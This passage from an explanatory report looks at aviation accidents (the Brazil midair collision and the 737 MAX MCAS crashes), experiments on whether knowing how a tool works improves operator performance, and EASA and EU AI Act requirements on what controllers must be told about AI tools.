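The controller for sector 5, the Brasília area, neither instructed the Legacy to fly at 36,000 feet nor told the next controller that the instruction was still outstanding. The NTSB's *U.S. Detailed Comments on Draft Final Report of Aircraft Accident* concludes that the sector 7 controller took "360", meaning 36,000 feet, to be a clearance that a colleague had already issued. He told the controller who relieved him that the Legacy was cleared to that altitude. Gol's 737 was coming the other way at 37,000 feet.

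The draft Brazilian report said that controllers "have always operated the system in this manner", so they presumably knew that the field could change by itself. But knowing this would not have told the sector 7 controller whether a colleague or the software had produced this particular 360, though it might have made him suspicious enough to ask. To know without asking, he needed a display that distinguished a clearance from a reminder, which the NTSB recommended. The NTSB added that typing in a new altitude gives controllers a second chance to check that they have issued it correctly, a chance the automatic change removed.

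The other number, the reported altitude, also became misleading when the Legacy's transponder stopped transmitting, because the software replaced it with an estimate from air defence radar. AINonline's *Brazil Cenipa report blames pilots, ATC in midair* (2008) notes that controllers were not supposed to use this estimate to separate civilian aircraft. By coincidence, the estimates at first seemed to show the Legacy descending towards 36,000 feet, as the controller expected.

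A letter Z on the label marked the estimate, and the circle around the aircraft's symbol had disappeared. The NTSB saw no reason to doubt that controllers understood these signs, and concluded that they had either missed them or not given them enough weight. The case is therefore weak support for teaching controllers more about the radar. The NTSB wanted the estimate to appear only when a controller asked for it.

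The Brazilian and American investigators disagreed about the software. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Brazilian report noted that a controller had failed to notice the difference between the Legacy's actual and planned altitudes, but did not fault the display. The NTSB said that making two different kinds of information look identical was a latent error. FlightGlobal's *Automated procedures may have contributed to accident* reported that IFATCA, the controllers' federation, had pointed to the automatic change soon after the accident. IFATCA represents the people who were being blamed, but the NTSB reached much the same view.

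Controllers had several other chances to prevent the collision. They were slow to act when they lost radio contact with the Legacy, and they kept planning for 1,000 feet of vertical separation, although the loss of both radio and transponder required 2,000. The Legacy's crew had flown for about an hour at an altitude that was unusual for their direction without querying it. They evidently did not realise that their transponder had stopped. Without it, TCAS could not warn either crew. The NTSB could not determine how the Legacy's crew had put the transponder on standby.

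### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The best-known case outside air traffic control is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had decided that pilots did not need to know that MCAS existed. This new software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to act when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated it repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

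In 2016 Boeing had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, arguing that MCAS would operate only far outside normal flight and that pilots would not notice it. Boeing's safety assessment also assumed that if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't, pilots would quickly recognise the effect and counter it with the controls. If the movement continued, they could cut off the stabiliser's electric power, following the runaway stabiliser procedure they already knew. That procedure is the same whatever the cause, so on this reasoning pilots did not need to know the cause.

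This goes further than leaving the inner workings to engineers, because pilots would not even know the function existed. The argument holds only if the effect looks the same to the pilot.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019), the NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, a false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. MCAS stopped moving the stabiliser when a pilot used the electric trim switches, then started again five seconds after the pilot released them. The crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and the NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers account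 for all the alerts that a failure can produce.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents. It also found that because Boeing had removed MCAS from the draft manual, the FAA board responsible for pilot training did not know enough about it to judge what training pilots needed.

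Some evidence supports Boeing's assumption. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but they noticed the stabiliser moving, cut off its power and completed the flight, with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit. They did not record in the aircraft's log that they had cut off the power. The next day's captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, and neither pilot cut off the power.

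Knowing that MCAS existed would have given the Lion Air crew a possible explanation for the movements that kept returning, and might have led them to the switches. But the second accident suggests that this knowledge was not enough. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA warned airlines about the fault and the procedure, and Boeing told them about MCAS by name. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, the crew of flight 302 cut off the power, but by then they were flying very fast with the nose trimmed down and could not turn the manual trim wheel. The recorded data indicate that they restored the power a few minutes later, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

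That crew needed to know how the system behaved: how soon to trim the nose back up before cutting the power, how hard the wheel becomes to turn at high speed, and that MCAS would resume if they restored the power. One fact about MCAS's inner workings might also have helped both crews. If they had known that the sensor behind the stall warning also controlled MCAS, they could have recognised a confusing set of alarms and movements as a single fault. A pilot could learn this in one sentence, without learning the rest of the program.

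A second function, an alert that the aircraft's two airflow sensors disagreed, by mistake worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell the airlines until after the first crash. Better information for pilots would not have fixed Boeing's poor design, which allowed readings from one sensor to move the stabiliser repeatedly. Indonesian investigators also found that the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had been wrongly calibrated and that maintenance staff had missed the error.

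### How often nothing happened

Investigators start from an accident and look back for what contributed to it. They rarely study the shifts on which people were just as badly informed but no accident occurred. If controllers were wrong about the state of some function on 40 percent of shifts, about 40 percent of accidents would occur on those shifts even if the mistakes made no difference.

The reports contain signs that such gaps were common. Most of the Zurich controllers the BFU interviewed had the same kind of gap as their colleague, but had not had a collision. After Guam, the FAA surveyed 105 air traffic staff at ten towers. The NTSB reports that those without special training in automation said they knew little about the altitude warning's settings, and that staff disagreed about who should respond to the warning at a tower served by another facility's radar. Brazil's software presumably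 changed the altitude field for many flights before one of them collided with another aircraft. Such a gap is clearly not enough to cause an accident, and the reports cannot show how much it raises the risk.

Investigations also can't show how often better knowledge prevented an accident. A controller who noticed that an alert was off, asked a colleague to stay and had no incidents that night would probably not appear in any of them.

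The rarity of accidents does not show that these gaps in knowledge are harmless. Safety functions exist for rare situations, so a controller may wrongly believe for years that one is working before it matters. At Überlingen, the BFU calculated that the missing function would have produced a warning almost two minutes before the controller acted. The calculation is good evidence of the effect of losing the alert, but not of how much it would have helped the controller to know it was lost.

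Employers could ask controllers at random moments on ordinary shifts which functions are working and compare the answers with the system's records. This would show how often controllers don't know whether a function is working, and which functions are involved. To find out whether this affects performance, researchers would also have to track what the controllers did next.

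## Does knowing the inner workings improve performance?

A single sensor drove both the stall warning and MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, and knowing that might have helped the crews. Investigators can't repeat the flights with better-informed pilots to find out, but psychologists can compare people who know how a simpler machine works with people who don't in a laboratory.

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, noted that people have strong intuitions both for and against the idea that understanding a machine helps someone operate it. It seems that it should help, but almost everybody can use a telephone, and very few people know how the network connects a call.

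### A control panel from the starship Enterprise

Kieras and Bovair built a small panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two buttons and four indicator lights. Participants had to make one of the lights flash. One group of 20 people learned ten procedures by rote, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Another 20 first studied how the device worked, then learned the same procedures. They learned that the panel fired the phasers, or beam weapons, of the starship in *Star Trek*. A diagram showed power flowing from the ship through an energy booster into two accumulators, and then from the selected accumulator to the phasers. They all had to pass a test on the diagram before going on.

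| | Learned by rote | Learned how it works first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct over all three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct after a week | 71% | 79% |
| Used a shortcut when there was one, after a week | 16% | 48% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

The group that studied the device did better on every measure in the table, but their training took longer overall because the lesson lasted 19 minutes on average and saved them less than 13 minutes of practice.

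The people who had studied the device also failed to use some of what they knew. In one malfunction, the phasers were broken but the main accumulator's light was on. The light meant that the accumulator was working, so there was no point in trying the other one. A week after training, only 2 of the 18 people who had studied the device got this right, compared with 4 of the 19 who had learned by rote. Most people in both groups had apparently adopted the simpler rule of always trying the other accumulator before giving up. Those who had studied the device also gave up without pressing the firing button about 50 times over the three tests, compared with about 15 times for the rote group, evidently because some of them had reasoned to the wrong conclusion.

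In a second experiment, ten new people had to work out the procedures for themselves. The five who had studied the diagram needed an average of 7.4 actions to find their first working procedure, when the minimum was 7. Four of the other five averaged 26, when 5 would have been enough. Some people in the group without the diagram decided that the device was random or that the experimenters were tricking them. By its third round of malfunctions, however, this group needed no more actions than the diagram group had needed in its second. Trial and error had taught them almost the same procedures, but more slowly. Controllers could learn about a conflict tool by trial and error in a simulator, but not with live traffic.

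The lesson had included the story, some general principles and the connections between the parts. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) separated the effects of these with 30 more people. Some learned which control acted on which part of the power's path, with or without the *Star Trek* story. Others read a passage of similar length about the imaginary physics of phasers, including antimatter and "energon rings", which didn't mention the controls. A final group learned nothing about the inside of the device. Those who knew what the controls acted on averaged 6.3 actions per problem, whether or not they had heard the story. Those who had read about the physics averaged 17.7, and those who had learned nothing averaged 24.3. The last two figures did not differ significantly, but each of those groups had only five people, so the physics may have helped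 a little.

A controller who knows that a conflict tool uses only the instructions somebody has entered can infer what to type in. Learning how the tool combines probabilities would not help with this. Kieras and Bovair concluded that useful knowledge of how a device works can be very superficial and incomplete, as long as it helps people infer what to do. They expected such knowledge to have little value when the procedure is simple or well practised.

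### Simulated process plants

Kieras and Bovair's panel did nothing until someone touched it, but air traffic keeps moving while the controller thinks. A simulated industrial plant is therefore a closer comparison. Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990), in *Process*, describe one such simulation, PLANT, as a series of tanks connected by valves. The operator tries to produce as much as possible while dealing with failures such as stuck valves.

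Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, used PLANT to test what operators need to know. One group received only minimal instructions. The other three also received procedures, principles about how the plant's variables affect one another over time, or both. A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, but the extra instruction had no effect on production or on how well people diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The groups with procedures did keep the plant more stable.

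This experiment is the most direct evidence against teaching operators theory, since the participants learned the principles and still did no better. In her dissertation on the experiment, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, Morris (1983) recommended that training programmes use theory sparingly and that designers help operators use the knowledge they already have. One group was taught the principles, the procedures and how the two were related, and it was no better at diagnosing unfamiliar failures. This weakens the objection that nobody had shown people how to apply the principles.

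A later experiment found the opposite. Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007), in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, trained two groups for six hours on a simulated air supply for a spacecraft cabin, emphasising knowledge of the system for one group and procedures for the other. Both groups then operated the simulation for three hours, with loud noise during the middle hour. The group whose training emphasised knowledge of the system controlled it better, especially when faults were complex or less familiar. The group trained on procedures did better on lower-priority tasks, and the noise affected them less.

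It is hard to know why the two results differ. The simulations were different, and six hours may have given people enough time to learn how to use their knowledge. The cabin simulation can also include problems that reward such knowledge. For example, if an operator cannot switch on the cooler, a procedure for doing so is useless, but an operator who knows how nitrogen affects the temperature can work out that letting in more cold nitrogen will lower it.

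In *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues (2008) used the same simulation to test training in rules of thumb, which fall between theory and procedures. The 39 participants were trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies. Everyone learned the procedures, and about half also spent 25 minutes on six rules of thumb, such as taking care not to confuse one fault with another. The others spent that time hearing about how the European space programme selects astronauts. When the researchers tested them a week later, the rules were on a card, on three posters and projected on the wall.

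| | With rules of thumb | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 37.0% | 53.3% |
| Control failures during complex faults | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Fatigue, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 53.6 | 36.7 |
| Score for understanding the system, out of 21 | 9.6 | 10.4 |

The rules helped people find the fault but did not improve their understanding of the system. People with the rules also became more tired and had more trouble keeping the cabin stable when faults were new or complex. Sauer and colleagues suggest that the advice to think carefully about a fault may have conflicted with the advice to act quickly. A controller who stops to diagnose a faulty tool faces the same conflict, because the traffic still needs attention.

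### Knowing why or when an aid might err

The operators in those experiments were running the plant themselves. A controller who receives a warning or advisory makes a narrower decision, whether to rely on it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments on this decision with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with the help of an automated aid, whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier.

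Participants trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both their trust and their reliance, even when neither was warranted.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how good the aid is. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust often doesn't match, and it can stay low long after a period of poor performance. An explanation could stop people from abandoning a good aid after one surprising mistake. However, the students' increased reliance on poor aids suggests that they excused the errors because they had an explanation for them.

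People may react differently if an explanation also tells them when to expect an error. Suppose the aid sometimes mistakes shadows for people. A student who knows this can check the slides with shadows more carefully and rely on the aid for the rest. A student who is told only that the aid sometimes makes mistakes because the images are complicated can't tell which slides to check. Similarly, a controller using a conflict tool could act on "predictions for eastbound flights are running late today" more easily than on "wind can make predictions inaccurate".

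In 2019, Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied knowing when an AI makes errors separately from knowing why. Participants in an online experiment judged whether objects on an imaginary production line were defective, and could either accept an AI's recommendation or work out the answer themselves. They learned from experience where the AI went wrong, and did better when its errors followed a short, consistent rule than when the rule was complicated or the errors were partly random. They did not need to know how the AI reached its answers. The same year, Bansal and colleagues also found that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the human-AI team perform worse, because the new version errs in cases where people have learned to trust the old one.

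Controllers also learn from experience where their tools are weak, so both results are relevant to them. If engineers retrain an advisory tool, controllers need to know which of its old weak spots are gone and whether new ones have appeared, and they can't learn this from an improved average score.

### Explaining a recommender

Software that learns from data is usually harder to explain than a panel with two accumulators. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) tested whether people without a background in computing could understand such a system well enough to correct it. They built an internet radio station that chose songs from a library of more than 36,000. Listeners named an artist they liked, then adjusted the station by rating songs or telling it what kinds of music to prefer or avoid.

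All 62 participants received a 15-minute lesson on the controls. Half of them also spent 15 minutes learning how the station chose songs, for example how it identified similar artists from the words people write about them. Everyone then used the station at home for several days.

The longer lesson helped people understand the station better, and they still had that advantage when they returned on the fifth day. Neither group's average score changed significantly in between, so simply using the station taught people little about how it worked. Those whose understanding improved the most were significantly more likely to get the station to play what they wanted.

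This last result is weaker evidence than a comparison between the two lessons, because the researchers could not assign people to improve. People who got good results may have enjoyed the station more, experimented more and learned more as a result. The benefit also may not carry over to controllers, who normally can't retrain their tools, though they can change what they enter and whether they follow the advice.

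In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) then asked how much an explanation should contain. They distinguished an explanation's soundness, how much of its content is true of the system, from its completeness, how much of the system it covers. Their new music recommender used 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on a song's features. Explaining a choice with a single test on one feature made the explanation simpler but less sound, while leaving out some of the similar listeners whose tastes the recommender had used made it less complete.

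The researchers gave 17 people one of four versions of the explanation on paper and asked them after each song why they thought the system had recommended it. The researchers expected a version with moderate soundness and completeness to work best. Instead, people with the fullest and most accurate version got three of the top four scores for understanding and were the only ones who correctly described how the system selected songs. The least sound explanations took more mental effort, and people lost trust in them. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness.

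The experiment had only about four people per version, so this finding is only suggestive. It also measured understanding rather than performance, and the participants read and listened to music with no urgent tasks to attend to. A controller would have less time for a complete explanation. The problem with very unsound explanations is probably more relevant, since an explanation that doesn't match the tool's behaviour would also take a controller's time and attention.

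Even a true explanation can mislead people by what it leaves out. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) are concerned that people infer false information that an explanation never stated. They propose pairing explanations so that one fills gaps left by the other. For example, if a tool highlights one aircraft as the reason for a proposed turn, a second explanation could show whether the tool would still propose the turn without that aircraft.

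Xuan and colleagues' proposal addresses a current problem, but it doesn't show that people perform better with paired explanations. The 2012 and 2013 results may not apply well to the large neural networks of 2026. Kulesza and colleagues could teach the main steps of their radio station in 15 minutes, but a large network may be impossible to describe that briefly.

### Scoring a mental model

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they ask questions or have people think aloud. Kulesza and colleagues used six multiple-choice questions for the radio station. Each described a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. A correct answer counted as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The researchers multiplied this by a confidence value from 1 to 4, based on how many answers the person had been able to rule out, and added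 up the results:

score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

Someone who was fully confident and right on four questions, but guessed wrongly on the other two, would score 4 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 14. Scores could range from −24 to 24, and people lost the most points for being confidently wrong. Penalizing confident errors most would make sense in a test for controllers, who may rely on a tool in a situation they have misunderstood.

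However, the questions were about what to do, so someone who knew how the station behaves could answer them all. In their 2013 experiment, Kulesza and colleagues instead subtracted the number of incorrect statements about the recommender from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Sauer and colleagues' questionnaire had 12 multiple-choice questions, each worth half a point for the right answer and half a point for explaining it, and three open questions worth up to 3 points each.

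Scores on tests of understanding don't reliably predict performance. Morris and Rouse's groups scored differently on a written test but produced about the same amount. In Sauer and colleagues' experiment, the group that diagnosed more faults correctly scored no higher for understanding. People can use knowledge that they can't put into words on a test, or score points for facts they never apply.

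Trainers could freeze a simulation and ask controllers whether a conflict tool will warn about a particular pair of aircraft in the next two minutes, and why. They should score the prediction and the reason separately, since a controller may get one right without the other. Trainers could then introduce an unfamiliar fault and see whether controllers who knew the reasons predicted its effects better than those who didn't.

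### Does useful knowledge always lead to an inference?

Kieras and Bovair's explanation is that knowledge of how a machine works helps if it lets people infer what to do. When the task is to judge an aid's advice, the equivalent is predicting when the aid will be wrong. The experiments fit this idea to different degrees:

| Experiment | What people could infer from the extra knowledge | Fit |
|---|---|---|
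| Kieras and Bovair | Which control to use and which part had failed | Good on most problems, but people missed an inference they had the facts to make |
| Kieras | An action from the connections, but not from the physics | Very good |
| Morris and Rouse | How the plant should respond | Poor, unless the principles were too general to use |
| Hockey and colleagues | How one part of the system affects another | Good for the main task |
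| Sauer and colleagues | How to approach a diagnosis, but nothing new about the system | Rules of thumb helped with diagnosis without better understanding |
| Dzindolet and colleagues | Why the aid might err, and perhaps when | Mixed, because reliance rose even when it should not have |
| Bansal and colleagues | When the AI would be wrong | Good, without knowledge of how it worked |
| Kulesza and colleagues (2012) | Which adjustment would change the music | Good, but the link with success is only a correlation |

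The idea could easily become circular, because if a lesson doesn't help, a supporter can claim that it didn't allow the right inference. Kieras avoided this by writing a program that worked out how to operate the panel from the connections in the diagram and a few rules about the flow of power. The program didn't need the story or the physics, so before running the experiment he predicted that people wouldn't either. The program also predicted where people would pause longer between actions because they had more to work out, and their response times supported this.

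Engineers could apply the same discipline to a controller's training. For each fact about the tool, they would write down a situation in which a controller who knew it would act differently. If nobody can think of one, they could leave the fact out. They could use the situations they do find as simulator exercises, which would test whether controllers actually make the inference as well as whether they are able to. That matters because most people who had studied the *Star Trek* panel knew what the accumulator's light meant and still tried the other accumulator.

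### From students to controllers

Most of the people in these experiments were students or other novices. Kieras and Bovair paid theirs five dollars a session, and none had a licence at stake. Working controllers differ from these participants in ways that could make knowledge of the software more or less useful.

Controllers know far more about traffic than the students knew about phasers, so they should find it easier to apply a fact about a conflict tool to a particular pair of aircraft. But after years with a tool, they may already know how it behaves in most situations. Kieras and Bovair thought that experts would rarely reason from a model of the device because they would have procedures for nearly everything. Knowing the inner workings would then help mainly with a new tool or an unusual failure, and controllers may have forgotten what they learned by then.

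Time pressure probably reduces the benefit. People could take as long as they needed with the *Star Trek* panel, but controllers have limited time to separate two converging aircraft. In Hockey and colleagues' experiment, noise was less of a problem for people trained on procedures, and reasoning about the software may also suffer when a sector is busy. The risk of losing their licence could make controllers check a tool more carefully than students do, but also more reluctant to overrule it.

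Jelsma and Bijlstra give practical reasons for using novices and simple machines. Realistic simulators are expensive and require long training, and the few qualified operators have previous knowledge that is hard to control. Jelsma and Bijlstra also report the view that simple simulations are best used to find ideas worth testing in more realistic conditions. By that standard, the results so far justify more realistic tests of teaching people how the parts of a system are connected, but not of teaching general theory.

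None of these experiments tested controllers. The studies of failed conflict detection and the trials of live explanations did test controllers, but they did not compare different depths of training. So the case for teaching controllers how their software works depends on results from other jobs.

A direct test would need more people than most studies of controllers have had. Sauer and colleagues found a difference of about 16 percentage points in wrong diagnoses, with a standard deviation of about 22 points within each group. Researchers would need nearly 30 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. A training college might find that many trainees over several courses, but testing trainees would not show how far years of experience with a tool can replace knowledge of its inner workings.

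All the trainees would learn the tool's functions and known limits. One group would then spend half an hour learning how the tool makes its predictions, while the other would spend that time practising with it, so extra training time could not explain any difference between them. Both groups would later handle busy traffic while the tool developed a fault that neither course had mentioned. The researchers would record when each trainee noticed the fault, whether they predicted which other warnings it would affect, and how well they kept the other aircraft apart. Repeating the test six months later would show how much of any benefit remained.

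## What rules and current projects say controllers must be told about AI tools

Kieras and Bovair could draw the workings of their *Star Trek* panel as one small diagram, so they could decide exactly what to teach. Nobody can draw such a diagram of a large neural network. Its developers know what data they trained it on and how well it did in tests, but they often can't explain in general terms why it selects a turn over a descent. Controllers can't reasonably be expected to know more than the developers do, so regulators have to decide what else to ask for.

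The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, has published the most detailed scheme. EASA wants people who use an AI tool at work to understand the tool's purpose, its limits and their own role. It reserves the technical detail for engineers and investigators. Most of the scheme is still in draft.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI by its relationship with the "end user", the person who works with it. EASA (2026) summarised four main levels for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest draft, also describe the sub-levels. The examples in the last column are invented.

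| Level | What the AI does | Possible use in a control centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no direct contact with the user | Estimating the accuracy of each radar |
| 1A | Helps the user take in information | Highlighting aircraft that may conflict |
| 1B | Helps the user choose what to do | Proposing a descent |
| 2A | Acts automatically in support of the user's goal, under a fixed division of tasks | Sending the turns for a conflict that the controller has delegated |
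| 2B | Pursues a shared goal with the user, and can renegotiate who does what | Offering to take a flight when the sector gets busy |
| 3A | Has full authority, while a person at a distance can step in when alerted | Separating aircraft at night, with a supervisor on call |
| 3B | Has full authority with no person involved | Separating drones in airspace of their own |

From Level 2 upward, controllers have a greater need to know which actions the software can take without their approval. Kirwan sees the biggest change between 2A and 2B, because no AI in civil aviation yet negotiates with its users and starts tasks on its own.

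EASA published guidance on Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024, in the second issue of a concept paper. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The public had three months to comment, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The specifications are generic, but Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would build them into the rules for each area of aviation, which would include controllers' work. As of late May 2026, EASA's running list, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, did not include the second proposal, and EASA's September paper mentions only the first proposal.

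EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 and more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Project Bluebird used for one of its agents. EASA does not regard a concept paper as definitive guidance, so no controller or employer has to follow this one yet.

### One explanation for the controller and another for the investigator

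EASA distinguishes operational explainability, which gives the end user the right information in the right detail at the right time, from development explainability, which gives engineers, certifiers and accident investigators a deep technical view. An EASA concept paper from before 2024 already covered the two under separate headings, and it grouped explanations for use after an operation with those for developers.

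Suppose a neural network proposes that an airliner turn 10 degrees right. The controller might see the crossing aircraft that prompted the proposal and the expected distance between the two aircraft. An investigator would want to know which version of the network was running, what data it had received and how it had scored the alternatives. The software has to record all of this at the time, since the investigator may not start until days later.

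Kirwan defends the split by arguing that no amount of theoretical training would let a pilot follow a complex AI's reasoning, and that the pilot needs an extra layer of explanation in operational language. If the same is true of controllers, the National Research Council's 1998 advice to teach "the logic and algorithms" cannot apply literally to such systems.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected to this kind of conclusion in its response to EASA's 2025 proposal. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association considers black-box systems unsuitable and believes that calling a system AI should not lower the level of understanding required. This position is consistent, but it would exclude many neural networks, including some that might prevent more conflicts than simpler tools. EASA would instead accept some software that users cannot fully understand,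 but would ask for other evidence that it is safe.

The split also has a weakness that neither of EASA's two audiences can fix alone. Controllers depend on the simplified explanation but cannot check whether it is faithful. Engineers, who do not depend on it, therefore have to use the technical view to test the explanations that controllers will see.

### Operating limits

Engineers normally show that aviation software is safe by tracing all its behaviour back to written requirements. They can't do this for behaviour that a neural network learned from examples. EASA instead uses an operational domain, which is a precise description of the conditions the system is built to handle. The developer provides evidence that the system works in those conditions, and somebody then has to make sure it operates only within them.

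EASA's 2024 concept paper calls for software that monitors whether inputs stay within the range and distribution the AI was designed for, and alerts users when they do not. It also calls for training in what to do after such an alert. This is sensible, because a message that a tool is "outside its operating domain" doesn't help a controller who doesn't know whether to ignore its next proposal, switch it off or reduce the traffic.

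But the boundary can be hard to draw. Suppose a conflict tool's training data include winds of up to 120 knots and airspeeds from 280 to 500 knots. A turboprop flying at 300 knots into a 90-knot headwind has a ground speed of 210 knots. Its airspeed and the wind are both within range, so checking each separately finds nothing wrong. Yet the data may contain hardly any aircraft with such a low ground speed, and the tool's predictions for this one may be poor. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operations into limits for the network, and calls defining those limits a key remaining challenge. Until developers can do this well, controllers will sometimes get no alert when they need one.

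EASA also suggests questions that authorities can ask anyone seeking approval for an AI system, including what the system should not be used for, whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and how the organisation will detect a decline in performance after the system enters service. Individual controllers are poorly placed to detect a gradual decline. If a tool's error rate rises from 1 percent to 2 percent, a controller who sees 50 proposals a shift will receive, on average, one faulty proposal every shift instead of one every two shifts. The controller might need weeks to be sure of the change, whereas an employer that pooled the records of 100 controllers would have 5,000 proposals a day to analyse.

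### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people who oversee such a system must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

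These requirements would suit a control centre well, but they do not apply to one directly. The Act's list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, including rules on air traffic management. The Act therefore affects controllers only once EASA has drafted such rules and the Commission has adopted them.

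EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to these requirements and hopes to use the same framework in other areas of aviation later. Its plan for the whole task includes amending the rules on air traffic services and controllers' licences, among other regulations. A change to the licensing rules could eventually require controllers to learn about AI tools to qualify.

The rules still leave plenty of room for argument, because to "take into account" a requirement is weaker than to comply with it, and only safety components are covered. A tool that proposes instructions to aircraft would almost certainly count as a safety component, but one that only smooths the schedule of arrivals might not. The link between the two laws may also change, since the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both to simplify the AI rules.

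The EU AI Act does not ban large language models from safety-critical systems, although Kirwan wrote in 2025 that it does. EASA's 2026 draft covers these models but would limit how critical their functions could be.

### Requirements for designers

The FAA has also published guidance on AI for the engineers and programme managers who design and buy its systems. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on decision support tools for controllers, traffic managers and maintenance staff, which might generate alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend a way to resolve a conflict. Its co-authors include Nadine Sarter, who with David Woods found the gaps in airline pilots' knowledge of their flight computers. The guidance can influence what a tool shows its users, but it does not give controllers a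 right to any particular information. It adds to the FAA's general design standard, which dates from before the present generation of AI.

Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL developed his 165 requirements for HAIKU, a European research project on AI in aviation. They cover eight areas, from human-centred design to the readiness of the organisation. He and his colleagues applied them to two cockpit assistants and one control tower assistant, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA).

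ISA is for airports with a single runway. A neural network works out the order in which arriving and departing aircraft should use the runway, and the display shows each aircraft's place in that order. Suppose an arrival is 4 miles from the runway and a departure needs 100 seconds to take off ahead of it. At 120 knots, the arrival will land in two minutes, so the departure can go first. At 160 knots, it will land in 90 seconds, so ISA puts the arrival first. A controller who asks for the reason can see that the gap has become too small.

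If the controller does nothing, ISA adopts the new order after a short time, which is level 6 on Sheridan's scale. Controllers therefore most need to know that the new order takes effect unless they object, and how long they have to do so. A controller who was talking to a pilot when the numbers changed could still be working from the old order a moment later.

Kirwan wants controllers to practise with AI in realistic simulations, including ones where it fails or becomes unavailable. He concludes from the three prototypes that his requirements can be used at different stages of design and levels of autonomy, and that design teams find the approach acceptable. These findings about design teams are useful, but they don't show that controllers detect more of ISA's mistakes when its designers follow the requirements.

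### The demands sorted by kind of knowledge

The wording of these documents can be matched to the kinds of knowledge that a controller might have:

| Kind of knowledge | Exact wording | Source | Example for a conflict tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | "predefined task-allocation pattern with informative feedback to the end user" | EASA's definition of Level 2A, as Kirwan quotes it | Which instructions the tool sends by itself, and whether it has just sent one |
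| Allocation | "training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery" | EASA's September 2026 paper, on the human role | How to stop the tool and take its flights back |
| Behaviour | "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs" | The same paper, on transparency | That the tool takes no account of storms |
| Behaviour | "relevant capacities and limitations" | EU AI Act, Article 14 | How far ahead its predictions are reliable |
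| Reasons for one proposal | "why a course of action has been recommended (or taken)" | Kirwan, on operational explainability | Which aircraft prompted the turn |
| Inner workings | "internal architecture, data sources, and algorithmic processes" | Kirwan, on the technical kind of explainability | The network's structure and how it produced a score |

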